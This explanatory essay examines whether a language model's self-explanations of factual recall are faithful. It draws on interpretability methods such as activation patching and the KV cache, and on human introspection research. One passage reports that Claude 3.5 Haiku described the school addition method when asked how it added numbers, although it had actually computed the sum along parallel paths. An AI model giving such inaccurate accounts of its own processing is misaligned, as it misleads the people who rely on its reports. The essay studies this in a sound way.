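# Can a language model say why it recalled a fact, or only what it recalled?

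## What it means to ask why a fact was recalled

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a vast body of text. This process also stores facts in the weights. When a user asks for the capital of France without supplying a document, the model answers "Paris" from its weights alone. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this store parametric memory and distinguishes it from contextual memory, the temporary state that a model builds up while it processes a conversation. Here, recall means producing a fact from parametric memory in answer to a question.

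The user then asks, "Why Paris?" The model will readily give a reason, which might be that Paris is the seat of the French government or that every atlas marks it as the capital. Text in which a model describes how or why it gave an answer is called a self-explanation. It is harder to settle whether a self-explanation carries any information about how the weights produced "Paris", and that depends first on what the user means by "why".

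### Five questions in one word

The word "reason" raises this problem in the philosophy of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates it with Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. The supposed infidelity motivates Othello, and the fact that he believes in it explains his act. Each of these points could answer "Why did he do it?" or "Did he have any reason to?"

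A recalled fact calls for a different division. Five questions are worth keeping apart, as a working scheme rather than an established taxonomy.

| What "why" asks for | The question in full | A sample answer for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which internal steps produced the answer? | "Middle layers added information about the capital at the word 'France', and attention carried it to the end of the question." |
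| Cue | What in the prompt or the preceding text brought the fact up? | "The words 'capital' and 'France'." |
| Source | Did the fact come from a document or from training, and from which part of training? | "From training. The conversation contained no document about France." |
| Grounds | What evidence shows that the fact is true? | "The French president, government and parliament all sit there." |
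| Strength | How securely does the model hold the fact? | "Very securely. Rewording the question, or suggesting Lyon, would not change the answer." |

The mechanism entry only shows the form such an answer would take; it is not a finding about any particular model.

It is easy to confuse the source of an answer with the grounds for believing it. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave models a one-sentence document before asking for the capital of France. A model answers "Paris" whether the document is "The capital of France is Paris" or "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". Only the sentence about France could have supplied the answer, but the grounds for believing that Paris is the capital are the same in both conversations. Even when the document supports the answer, the model may have answered from memory. The difference between source and grounds matters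 when a document updates or contradicts what the model learned in training.

People can also recall a fact without recalling how they learned it. Most adults who know the capital of France have forgotten the lesson or book that taught them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* calls this the problem of forgotten evidence. The belief survives but the original evidence for it does not, and philosophers disagree about what still justifies the belief. Some point to the reliability of memory, others to the experience of seeming to remember. Either way, a person can firmly believe a fact, have no idea of its source, and offer grounds picked up years later. Ordinary training leaves a language model in a similar position, because it adjusts the weights without recording which page taught which fact.

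### Good grounds, no mechanism

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. A model asked why it answered "Paris" might reply that Paris is the seat of the French government. That is true and a good reason to believe the answer. But the model could give the same reply after recalling "Paris" from its weights, after copying it from a document, or after a user had typed the answer on the model's behalf. The reply is equally consistent with all three, so readers can't tell from it which one happened.

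A reader's approval does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights would accompany the correct answers, but every highlight would misdescribe what the system did. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation loses information by simplifying the process it describes.

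Researchers assess the faithfulness of explanations through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). One common proxy deletes the input words that an explanation treats as important and checks whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object that a language model may disregard the input and rely on its internal knowledge. For example, it may still predict the sentiment of a text after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed. This objection is stronger for factual recall, because an explanation such as "Paris is the seat of the French government" points to nothing in the question that an experimenter could delete.

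Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that self-explanations helped other models predict what the explaining model would do, and that for the best-performing models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This is evidence that self-explanations carry information about a model's decision criteria. But a statement of criteria can help with prediction without describing the steps that retrieve a fact.

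Confabulation is the usual word for an account of causes that has no basis in those causes. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, applies it to people who sincerely explain their choices without knowing what caused them. In the classic study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Position heavily influenced the choice, and participants systematically preferred the rightmost pair, but they cited features such as softness or colour. Under Bortolotti's definition, a confabulated explanation can be true, because a person without the relevant evidence can still be right by accident.

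Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, observes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model, too, may correctly describe itself as a transformer because training taught it to, without inspecting anything. Lindsey counts a self-report as grounded only if it would change when the internal state it describes changed. In a language model, confabulation means a sincere-sounding explanation made up without access to the real cause.

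Some poor explanations answer a different question from the one intended. Bortolotti imagines a participant called Swati who is asked "why did you choose this pair?" about some stockings, takes this as a request to justify the choice, and replies that the pair is the brightest. Swati is wrong about the stockings but has not tried to describe what caused the choice. A model that answers "why Paris?" with facts about the French government may likewise be justifying its answer rather than describing what caused it. A test for confabulation about mechanism therefore has to ask how the model produced the answer.

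### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. The running total is called the token's residual stream.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention moves information between positions, so that a token's stream can take in material from earlier tokens. MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the information at one position and see nothing of the others. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, a layer updates the vector *h*ᵢ at position *i* in two steps:

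*h*ᵢ ← *h*ᵢ + Attention(*h*₁, …, *h*ᵢ)

*h*ᵢ ← *h*ᵢ + MLP(*h*ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes an idealised case of recall with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". Attention brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP block there detects the combination, and its outgoing weights add associated facts, such as that this person plays basketball. Attention then carries the sport to the position of "plays", where the model predicts "basketball". The weights store the fact, which is absent from the prompt, as a standing disposition that the name triggers. Beckmann writes that in the simplest version, a single weight could hold the link between the player and the sport.

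At every layer, attention computes a key vector and a value vector from each token's stream. The key helps determine how much later tokens draw on that position, and the value holds what they receive. The model saves both in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. By the time the user asks "why?", the computation that produced "Paris" is over, and only the text and the cache remain. A self-explanation that reports on the original recall has to draw on the cached keys and values. Without them, the model can only reason from the visible text and its general knowledge, as it would about someone else's answer.

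The cache holds more than a copy of the words. Afendulev and colleagues point out that the same question leaves different entries depending on which document came before it. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes the cache as a structured record of intermediate conclusions. When the experimenters edited the cached entries for a single field of a prompt, the model's output did not reflect the edit, because the model had already stored the conclusion drawn from that field in the entries for later tokens. Those conclusions came from material in the prompt, though, and recall from the weights may leave less of a record.

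### Activation patching

The presence of a value in the network doesn't prove that it affects the answer. Researchers test whether it does with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a procedure that can be applied to a pair of capitals.

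1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Left alone, the model continues with "France" and "Italy".
2. Choose the internal values to test, for instance the residual stream at the city's name after layer 10.
3. Run the model on the Paris prompt and save those values.
4. Run it on the Rome prompt, but overwrite the corresponding values with the saved ones.
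5. Compare the probabilities of "France" and "Italy". A jump towards "France" means that the copied values carry information that the model uses to pick the country.
6. Repeat for other layers, positions and components, until the results form a map.

Suppose that copying activations at the city's name changes the answer from "Italy" to "France" in early layers, but in late layers only copying them at the final word, "of", has this effect. Attention must then have moved the information that determines the answer from the city's name to "of" in the layers between. Most studies of where models retrieve facts rely on maps of this kind, which show the layers and positions where copying changes the answer.

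Copying a model's internal values from a run on a prompt about Paris into a run on the same prompt about Rome tests whether those values are sufficient to produce "France". Copying the Rome values into the Paris run tests whether the original values were necessary. The two tests can disagree. If two components must both carry "Paris" before the model says "France", copying only one into the Rome run won't produce "France", but replacing either one in the Paris run will prevent it. If either component is enough by itself, copying one into the Rome run will produce "France", but replacing one in the Paris run may not change the answer because the other compensates.

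Patching also traces only what differs between the prompts. The Paris and Rome pair can reveal how a model handles the city, but not what makes it answer with a country, since both prompts call for one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the conclusions can also depend on the choice of metric and how the prompt is corrupted.

### What there would be to report

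An account of how a model recalled a fact can be faithful only if there is a state between the question and the answer that causes the answer and that people can name in words. We call such a state articulable intermediate structure.

Written long multiplication has such states on the page. To multiply 47 by 36, a pupil writes 282 (47 times 6) and 1,410 (47 times 30), then adds them to get 1,692. If asked why the answer is 1,692, the pupil can point to the two partial products. The answer depends on them, so changing 282 to 292 before the addition would change the result to 1,702.

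Inside a network, each condition can fail. A state in the last layer that amounts to "say Paris" is already the answer, so it isn't an intermediate step the model could report. A causal state may be a pattern spread over thousands of numbers that matches no human concept. Information may also be present without affecting the answer. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from internal values, but Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn that successful decoding does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. They compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond represents nothing.

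Some states inside models meet all the conditions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated internal features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those features and activated ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento". But that prompt requires two facts in sequence. Recalling the capital of France requires only one, and it is far from obvious that the model uses an intermediate step like Texas to get from "France" to "Paris".

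Models may misreport even states that are easy to put into words. The same model added 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and another working out that it ended in 5. Both steps are easy to describe, but when the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model gave the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

There are four competing views of what a model's explanation of why it recalled a fact can contain. The first is that recall runs from question to answer without any intermediate state that words could describe, so the model has nothing to report. The second is that a model infers its reports about its memory from cues, such as the topic and wording of the question, that an outside observer could also use. The third is that processing leaves internal traces that a model can learn to read and describe accurately. The fourth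 is that reasoning written before the answer helps retrieve the fact, and so is part of the recall mechanism.

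## The view that recall leaves nothing to report

Psychologists developed this view about people decades before anyone could ask a language model. Their standard example is a mother's maiden name. Most people can give it at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came to them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) borrowed the example from the psychologist George Miller to illustrate how little people notice of how their own memory works.

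Anyone who holds this view has to explain why people have so little to say about recall, and where their reasons come from when they do give some.

### What passes through short-term memory

Ericsson and Simon give the best account of why recall would leave nothing to report in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They treat a report about one's own thinking as behaviour like any other, and ask what information a person must have had to produce it. In their model, long-term memory is large and fairly permanent, while short-term memory holds only the few familiar items, perhaps four, that the person is attending to. A person can report what is in short-term memory now, or what was there earlier and lasted long enough to enter long-term memory. If a step of processing never passed through short-term memory, the person can't remember it and can only guess.

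Ericsson and Simon illustrate this with two arithmetic problems. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will at various moments hold in mind the 7, the 3 to carry, the partial product 315 and finally 765, and could report any of them. Someone adding 3 to 4 holds in mind the 3, the 4, the plus sign and the 7. Adults in our culture recall this answer from memory as if from a table, so they have no further details to report.

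Both examples are arithmetic, so the contrast is between working out an answer and looking it up, not between topics. Recall can also involve many steps. A person trying to remember a name may go from cue to cue for tens of seconds, and each cue is briefly available to report. Nisbett and Wilson had an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name: he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They objected that he could not say how he had retrieved the uncle's surname. On Ericsson and Simon's model, the uncle's surname still counts as an intermediate result. People can report each recall in a sequence, but not the process that produced it.

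Practice leaves people with fewer intermediate steps to report. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs much faster but no longer makes its intermediate results available. In one study they cite, people learned pairs of syllables, and most reported using a linking item from an earlier list. Fewer did so after ten extra rounds of practice. What a person can report therefore depends on how much they have practised the material as well as on the question, and the capital of France is a very well-practised fact.

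The view is weakest in its evidence about recall itself. Ericsson and Simon write that retrieving familiar information frequently leaves only the final product in short-term memory, but add that this is so familiar that nobody appears to have tested it by experiment. They rely instead on introspective studies from the early twentieth century. They had much firmer support for their claims about problem solving, where they could check what people said against the moves those people made. By 1993, when the revised edition of their book *Protocol Analysis* appeared, psychologists generally accepted such verbal reports as data about specific tasks.

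### Reasons that anyone could have given

People who can't answer questions about memory answer readily when asked why they chose, liked or did something. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where these answers come from. In their best-known demonstration, the stocking study described earlier, 52 passers-by preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position unprompted, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

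Another of their experiments comes closer to recall. They had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs and then name an example of each of several categories, such as detergents. Eight of the pairs were meant to prompt particular answers, as "ocean" and "moon" were meant to prompt Tide. On average the pairs doubled the frequency of these answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but when asked why they had given each answer, they almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

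When the experimenters asked about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students had noticed an influence. For each answer, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of the number who had been influenced. The result ranged from 0% to 244%, so for some answers no influenced student reported it, and for others far more students reported an influence than were estimated to have been influenced.

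This is good evidence that people can miss the cue that brought an item to mind, but weaker evidence that the reasons they gave were false. If 10% of students name Tide unprompted and 20% name it after seeing the word pair, roughly half of the students who named it after the word pair would have done so anyway, and the brand's fame may well be why. Nisbett and Wilson concede more generally that their participants may often have been right to think another influence mattered more.

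To find out where such reasons come from, Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, asked women to read a long file on a female applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether participants were told they would soon meet her. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, estimated how such details would affect their judgment of someone. The researchers then compared the participants' reports and the observers' estimates with the details' actual effects on the ratings.

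| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows good grades ought to count, and the observers' estimates were just as accurate (0.98). Whether participants were right or wrong, their reports closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by judging which causes seem plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them.

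They argued that a report shows awareness of a process only if it is more accurate than one from an observer who knows only the general situation. This test still applies, and passing it is evidence of privileged access, meaning information a system has about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

### What the replies leave standing

Smith and Miller (1978) argued in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and had defined causes in a way that put them out of participants' reach. They also reanalysed the job applicant study and found clear evidence that participants had access to their own mental processes. They thought researchers should ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than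 whether they have it.

Ericsson and Simon explain the complaint about causes in their reply. In a typical experiment of this kind, the cause is a difference between two groups, and each participant belongs to only one. After one study, the experimenter told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. They had no memory of the average, so they could only speculate. Ericsson and Simon also thought that many questions were asked after the relevant information had left short-term memory. Nisbett and Wilson say that researchers had nearly always asked straight away, often within seconds.

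The two sides read the same experiment differently. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that instead. Nisbett and Wilson took this as a sign that even correct mentions of the real hint were guesses. Ericsson and Simon point out that the people in Maier's study who said the solution had come to them in a single step did not remember the hint, while everyone who described several steps did. Their model predicts this if the hint stays in short-term memory only when the solution takes some working out.

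The strongest evidence against general scepticism comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. For homes, the average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and for films it was 0.57. Many participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly.

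Participants in these studies also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test, which asks whether people report the influences on their choices more accurately than observers can infer them. Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. For homes, the participants' reports still explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' reports did, and for films they explained five times as much. A sample of 147 decision scientists had expected a correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

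None of this applies easily to recall. The participants were weighing attributes in front of them, and the researchers had told them beforehand to pay attention to how they chose. On Ericsson and Simon's model, those are good conditions for an accurate report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related point about the stocking study, arguing that the proper target of introspection is the process of deciding, whereas sceptics treat it as the causes of the decision. In the terms used earlier, the researchers in the stocking study asked about a cue, and failing to spot a cue does not show that people are unaware of the mechanism.

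But the two camps hardly disagree about recall. Nisbett and Wilson say that people have almost no awareness of the workings of memory, and Ericsson and Simon list direct retrieval among the automatic processes that people can't report. People can still judge where they learned a fact, or whether they know it at all, without observing the retrieval. They usually answer the maiden name question with "it just came to me". That may be the most accurate answer available, because people who give it don't claim more than they know, unlike those who gave reasons for naming Tide.

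### The same sum, retrieved or worked out

Comparing how people recall a capital city with how they do long multiplication changes the subject matter as well as the process. Simple addition avoids this problem, because one adult may know the answer to 7 + 4 by heart while another works it out.

Adults take longer to add larger numbers, even when both are single digits. Psychologists had tried to explain this while assuming that adults always retrieve the answers from memory. In *Selection of procedures in mental addition*, LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) asked people how they had solved each sum and compared these reports with their solution times. The slowdown came mainly from sums above 10, where participants more often reported using a procedure other than retrieval. For 7 + 4, a person might add 3 to make 10 and then add 1. For 6 + 7, they might double 6 and add 1.

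This is the clearest evidence from humans for the view. People who used a procedure can name an intermediate result, such as the 10, but people who retrieved the answer can't. Solution times provide a check independent of self-reports. Since the topic and the question are the same in both cases, the difference in what people can report must come from how they reached the answer.

The reports are an imperfect guide, though. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) found that instructions favouring one kind of strategy changed how often adults said they had used it. The instructions may have changed what people said, how they added, or both. Metcalfe (2010), in a doctoral thesis on mental arithmetic, calls the subjectivity of such reports a well-known problem. Metcalfe also found that people were more likely to calculate in addition and retrieve in multiplication when they heard a problem instead of reading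 it, so seemingly minor features of a task can change people's methods.

Solution times also rise with size among sums of 10 or less, even when researchers count only the sums that people say they retrieved. Larger sums may be less familiar and so slower to look up, or some of these retrievals may be fast counting that people don't notice. "I just knew it" is therefore good evidence that a person has no steps to report, but not that there were no steps. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that people's reports are fairly reliable for what they contain, but not for what they leave out.

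### The argument applied to language models

A language model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France looks very much like a person adding 3 and 4. The question is single-hop, meaning that a single stored association can answer it. The model produces each token in one forward pass, which is a single run of the computation through all its layers.

1. The model forms its answer to a single-hop question within a forward pass.
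2. It writes no intermediate result as text between the question and the answer.
3. Whatever a model does not write down leaves nothing behind that it could read later.
4. So when the user asks "why?", the model has only the visible conversation and its general knowledge to go on.
5. An explanation based on these alone is an inference about the recall, of the kind an outside observer could also make.

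It follows that the model generates its explanation in response to a new question, and the explanation contains no information about how the model retrieved "Paris". If the argument is sound, a model's reasons are like those Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave, which were sometimes correct, but only because a plausible theory happened to fit.

The first premise is nearly true by construction. A name with several tokens takes several passes, but the model has usually selected the name by the time it writes the first token. The second premise is true unless the model reasons in writing before it answers.

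The third premise is the weak one. It is plausible for people, because on Ericsson and Simon's model a direct retrieval places nothing in short-term memory except its result. A transformer keeps much more, because its KV cache holds entries from every layer. If *h*ᵢ is the vector at position *i* as it enters a given layer, that layer stores

*k*ᵢ = *W*ₖ*h*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ = *W*ᵥ*h*ᵢ

where *W*ₖ and *W*ᵥ are matrices of trained weights. (The formula leaves out some details, such as how the model marks each token's position.) Suppose that by layer 15 the model has assembled some information about the French capital at the last word of the question. The keys and values of layer 16 are computed from that state, and they are still in the cache when the user asks "why?". Some systems discard the cache between turns, but they rebuild essentially the same entries when they process the conversation again.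 Automatic retrieval in a person may leave no trace to consult, but in a model it leaves one at every layer.

Each layer can read only the trace entries stored at its own level, so information that first appears late in the original recall also reaches the new computation late, with few layers left to turn it into words. The final layer's output never enters the cache and survives only through the selected token. The model also may not read a trace that is available to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition instead of its own steps, even though those steps were easy to put into words. Researchers can test whether a model uses these entries by moving them from one conversation to another and seeing whether its account changes.

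Without the third premise, what matters is the information the explanation draws on, not the fact that it is a new answer to a new question. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 and is later asked how they did it is also answering a new question, but they can remember calculating 7 × 45 = 315 along the way.

A defender of the view can give up the third premise and still argue that the cache contains nothing worth reporting. If the pattern for "France's capital" directly triggers the pattern for "Paris", the cache may preserve both patterns perfectly and still contain no intermediate step that could be put into words. The argument would then depend on how models retrieve facts rather than on what they fail to write down.

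## The view that reports about memory are inferred from cues

People who can't describe how an answer came to mind can still say useful things about their memory. They may know that they read a story in a newspaper rather than heard it from a friend, or feel sure that they know a name they can't recall right now. Many psychologists think people infer such things rather than read them from an internal record. On this view, a person notices how familiar the question seems, or what comes to mind when they try to answer it, and judges from these cues what they know or where they learned it.

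Reports inferred from cues will be right whenever the cues are good, so accuracy alone can't show that people have checked their memory directly. To test for that, psychologists have had to find or create cases where the cues mislead.

### Judging where a memory came from

Source memory is a person's memory of where, when or from whom they learned something. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argue that people usually judge the origin of a memory from its qualities, rather than by reading a label stored with it. Memories of real events tend to have more perceptual detail, such as colours and sounds, and more context, such as place and time. Memories of things a person imagined or worked out tend to contain more information about the mental effort that produced them.

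An encyclopedia article, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of someone deciding whether they took their medicine or only thought about taking it. If they remember the taste of the tablet, they will probably conclude that they took it. The same reasoning causes errors when a memory's qualities aren't typical of its origin, as when someone mistakes a dream for a real event.

A person can remember a fact but have no memory of where it came from. In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with amnesia who could recall details of a story he had read to her a few minutes earlier. She denied hearing any story and said the details were just an idea that had passed through her mind. This is known as source amnesia, and Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) studied it under controlled conditions in *Retrieval without Recollection*.

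Two experimenters told participants invented facts about famous and fictitious people, for example that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. Participants could only have learned these facts from one of the experimenters. The test also included real questions, such as which sport Babe Ruth played, so that "I read it in a newspaper" would remain a plausible answer about where they had learned a fact. Eight patients with severe memory disorders heard each question about an invented fact again after one or four other questions. Twenty-four students heard 54 invented facts. Half the students took the test 20 minutes later, and the other half took it after a week.

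| | Patients, within minutes | Students, after 20 minutes | Students, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts recalled | 30% | 55% | 31% |
| Recalled facts credited to the right experimenter | 37% | 85% | 58% |
| Recalled facts credited to the wrong experimenter | 24% | 12% | 36% |
| Recalled facts credited to guessing or an outside source | 39% | 3% | 6% |

After a week the students recalled no more than the patients did, but they made different mistakes about where they had learned the facts. They nearly always knew that one of the experimenters had told them a fact, but often forgot which one. The patients often didn't know that anyone had told them the fact. A generally weak memory therefore can't explain the patients' source amnesia, although Schacter and colleagues accept that healthy people might show as much of it after months or years.

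When the patients failed to credit either experimenter, they usually said they had guessed the answer or worked it out from what they knew about the person. In 30% of these cases they made up a source. One patient correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats, an invented fact, and said she had read it in a newspaper article.

The patients also answered all the real questions correctly and credited their knowledge to sources such as school, television and newspapers. Schacter and colleagues count these attributions as appropriate. They probably were, but nobody could check them, and anyone could have given them without remembering a particular lesson or broadcast. Like the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave, the attributions may have come from general beliefs about how people learn such things.

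### Knowing without remembering

Healthy people, too, have usually forgotten where they picked up their general knowledge. In 1985 the psychologist Endel Tulving introduced a method in which participants say whether they remember encountering an item or just know it. *Varieties of Recollective Experience* (Kihlstrom, 2020) describes remembering as conscious recollection of a past episode, and knowing as similar to retrieving general knowledge. Kihlstrom's experiments support a third category, feeling, in which an item merely seems familiar. How deeply people processed the items during study affected knowing and feeling differently. "I just know it" can therefore mean either secure knowledge or a vague sense of familiarity, unless the experimenter offers a separate answer for each.

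Martin Conway and colleagues reported in 1997 that students' knowledge of their course material shifted from "remember" to "just know". The students still knew the material but no longer connected it with the occasion when they learned it.

A person who says they learned the capital of France "at school, probably" is therefore likely to be inferring this from knowing that children learn capitals at school and that they went to school, rather than recalling a lesson. The answer is sensible and may well be true, but a stranger could have suggested it.

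In *I remember/know/guess that I knew it all along!*, Arnold and Lindsay study people's tendency to report that they already knew something they learned only recently. One explanation is that new information merges with what a person knew before, leaving no record of their earlier knowledge to consult. If so, people's reports about the history of their knowledge depend on what they know now.

### Feeling that one knows

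People sometimes feel sure that they know an answer they cannot recall. This feeling of knowing seems to be the strongest evidence for direct access to memory, because the person appears to detect the answer without retrieving it.

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether the feeling of knowing is accurate in two experiments with 22 and 16 participants. Participants tried to recall the answers to some questions, judged whether they would recognise each answer they couldn't recall, and then took a multiple-choice test. One question, about the solar system, offered Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as answers (quoted in Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984). Hart found that people's judgments were a relatively accurate guide to which answers they would recognise. Later studies have repeatedly found that such judgments are better than chance but far from perfect.

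Hart proposed that people have a memory monitor, which detects whether an item is in storage. This would let a person stop searching for something they had never learned and avoid relearning something they already knew. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares such a monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which lists file names so that a user can check whether a file exists without opening it.

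Two other explanations don't require a monitor. People may judge by how familiar the question is, since they tend to know more about things they have often come across. Or they may start looking for the answer and judge by how much comes to mind. Either method would produce fairly accurate judgments in everyday life, so Hart's result doesn't show which of the three accounts is right.

### Familiar questions

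Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, separated familiarity with a question from knowledge of its answer. They gave people unfamiliar arithmetic problems with two-digit numbers, such as 23 × 27, and repeated some of them so often that people gradually memorized the answers. Each time a problem appeared, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and calculating it. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. Correct retrievals earned far more than correct calculations, which gave people a reason to choose retrieval whenever they thought they knew the answer.

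Most of their choices were right. But some problems combined familiar numbers with a different operation, so people who had practised multiplying two numbers now had to add them, or the reverse. They did not know the answers to these problems, yet they chose retrieval as often as they did for the problems they had practised. If they had been detecting whether the answer was in memory, they would not have made this mistake. Across the experiments, how often people had seen the parts of a problem predicted their choices better than whether they knew its answer.

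This result left open the possibility that people may have mistaken the altered problem for the original, begun to retrieve the old answer, and taken that as a sign that they knew the new one. They would then have been judging by an answer, though the wrong one. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, ruled this out with problems that people saw often but rarely answered. On five of every seven presentations, on average, the screen went blank as soon as people had chosen between retrieving and calculating. These problems became more familiar each time, but people had little chance to learn the answers.

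Half of the problems used an invented operation called "sharp", so people could not have known the answers beforehand. To work out 52 # 34, they added the tens digits (5 + 3 = 8) and the units digits (2 + 4 = 6), multiplied 8 by 6 and then by 3 to get 144, and gave the last two digits, 44.

Merely seeing a problem made people more likely to choose retrieval. Once the researchers accounted for the total time people had spent looking at a problem, whether they usually or rarely answered it made no difference to that choice. Seeing a problem without answering it raised people's confidence, but it did not give them the answer or help them answer faster.

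Schunn and colleagues built a computer model to explain why a person would judge familiarity first instead of simply trying to retrieve the answer. The model represents memory as a network in which each number, each problem and each answer is a node. The nodes for 23 and 27 and for multiplication connect to the node for the problem 23 × 27, which in turn connects to its answer. A node's long-term strength *B* depends on when the person has encountered it:

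*B* = *c* Σ *t*ᵢ⁻ᵈ

Here *t*ᵢ is the time since the *i*th encounter, and *c* and *d* are positive constants. Each encounter adds to the total, but its contribution shrinks as time passes. For example, if *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, a problem seen one minute ago and four minutes ago has a strength of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

When a problem appears on the screen, activation spreads from the numbers to the problem node and then towards the answer. In the model, the choice to retrieve depends on the activation of the problem node, which rises before the answer becomes available. If the operation changes but the numbers stay the same, the numbers still activate the node for the old problem. The simulated choices closely matched people's.

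Recordings of brain activity fit this order of events. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the arithmetic task while measuring electrical activity at the scalp. Between 180 and 280 milliseconds after a problem appeared, the signal already differed depending on whether people went on to retrieve the answer correctly or chose to calculate it. The researchers suggest that people register how easily they perceive the problem before they search for an answer. Participants who never retrieved a correct answer in time did not show the difference.

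Familiarity has a similar effect outside arithmetic. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, had people learn pairs of words and later recall the second word when they saw the first. Half of the first words also appeared in a separate task, in which people rated how pleasant each word was. People had a stronger feeling of knowing for these pairs, but they were no better at recalling the second word. Having people generate the second word during learning, instead of reading it, improved recall but left the feeling of knowing unchanged.

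A third experiment, with general-knowledge questions, gave a less clear result, because showing people the answer beforehand also strengthened their feeling of knowing. Schwartz and Metcalfe saw problems with its design and ran a fourth to correct them. They concluded that the feeling depended on familiarity with the cue.

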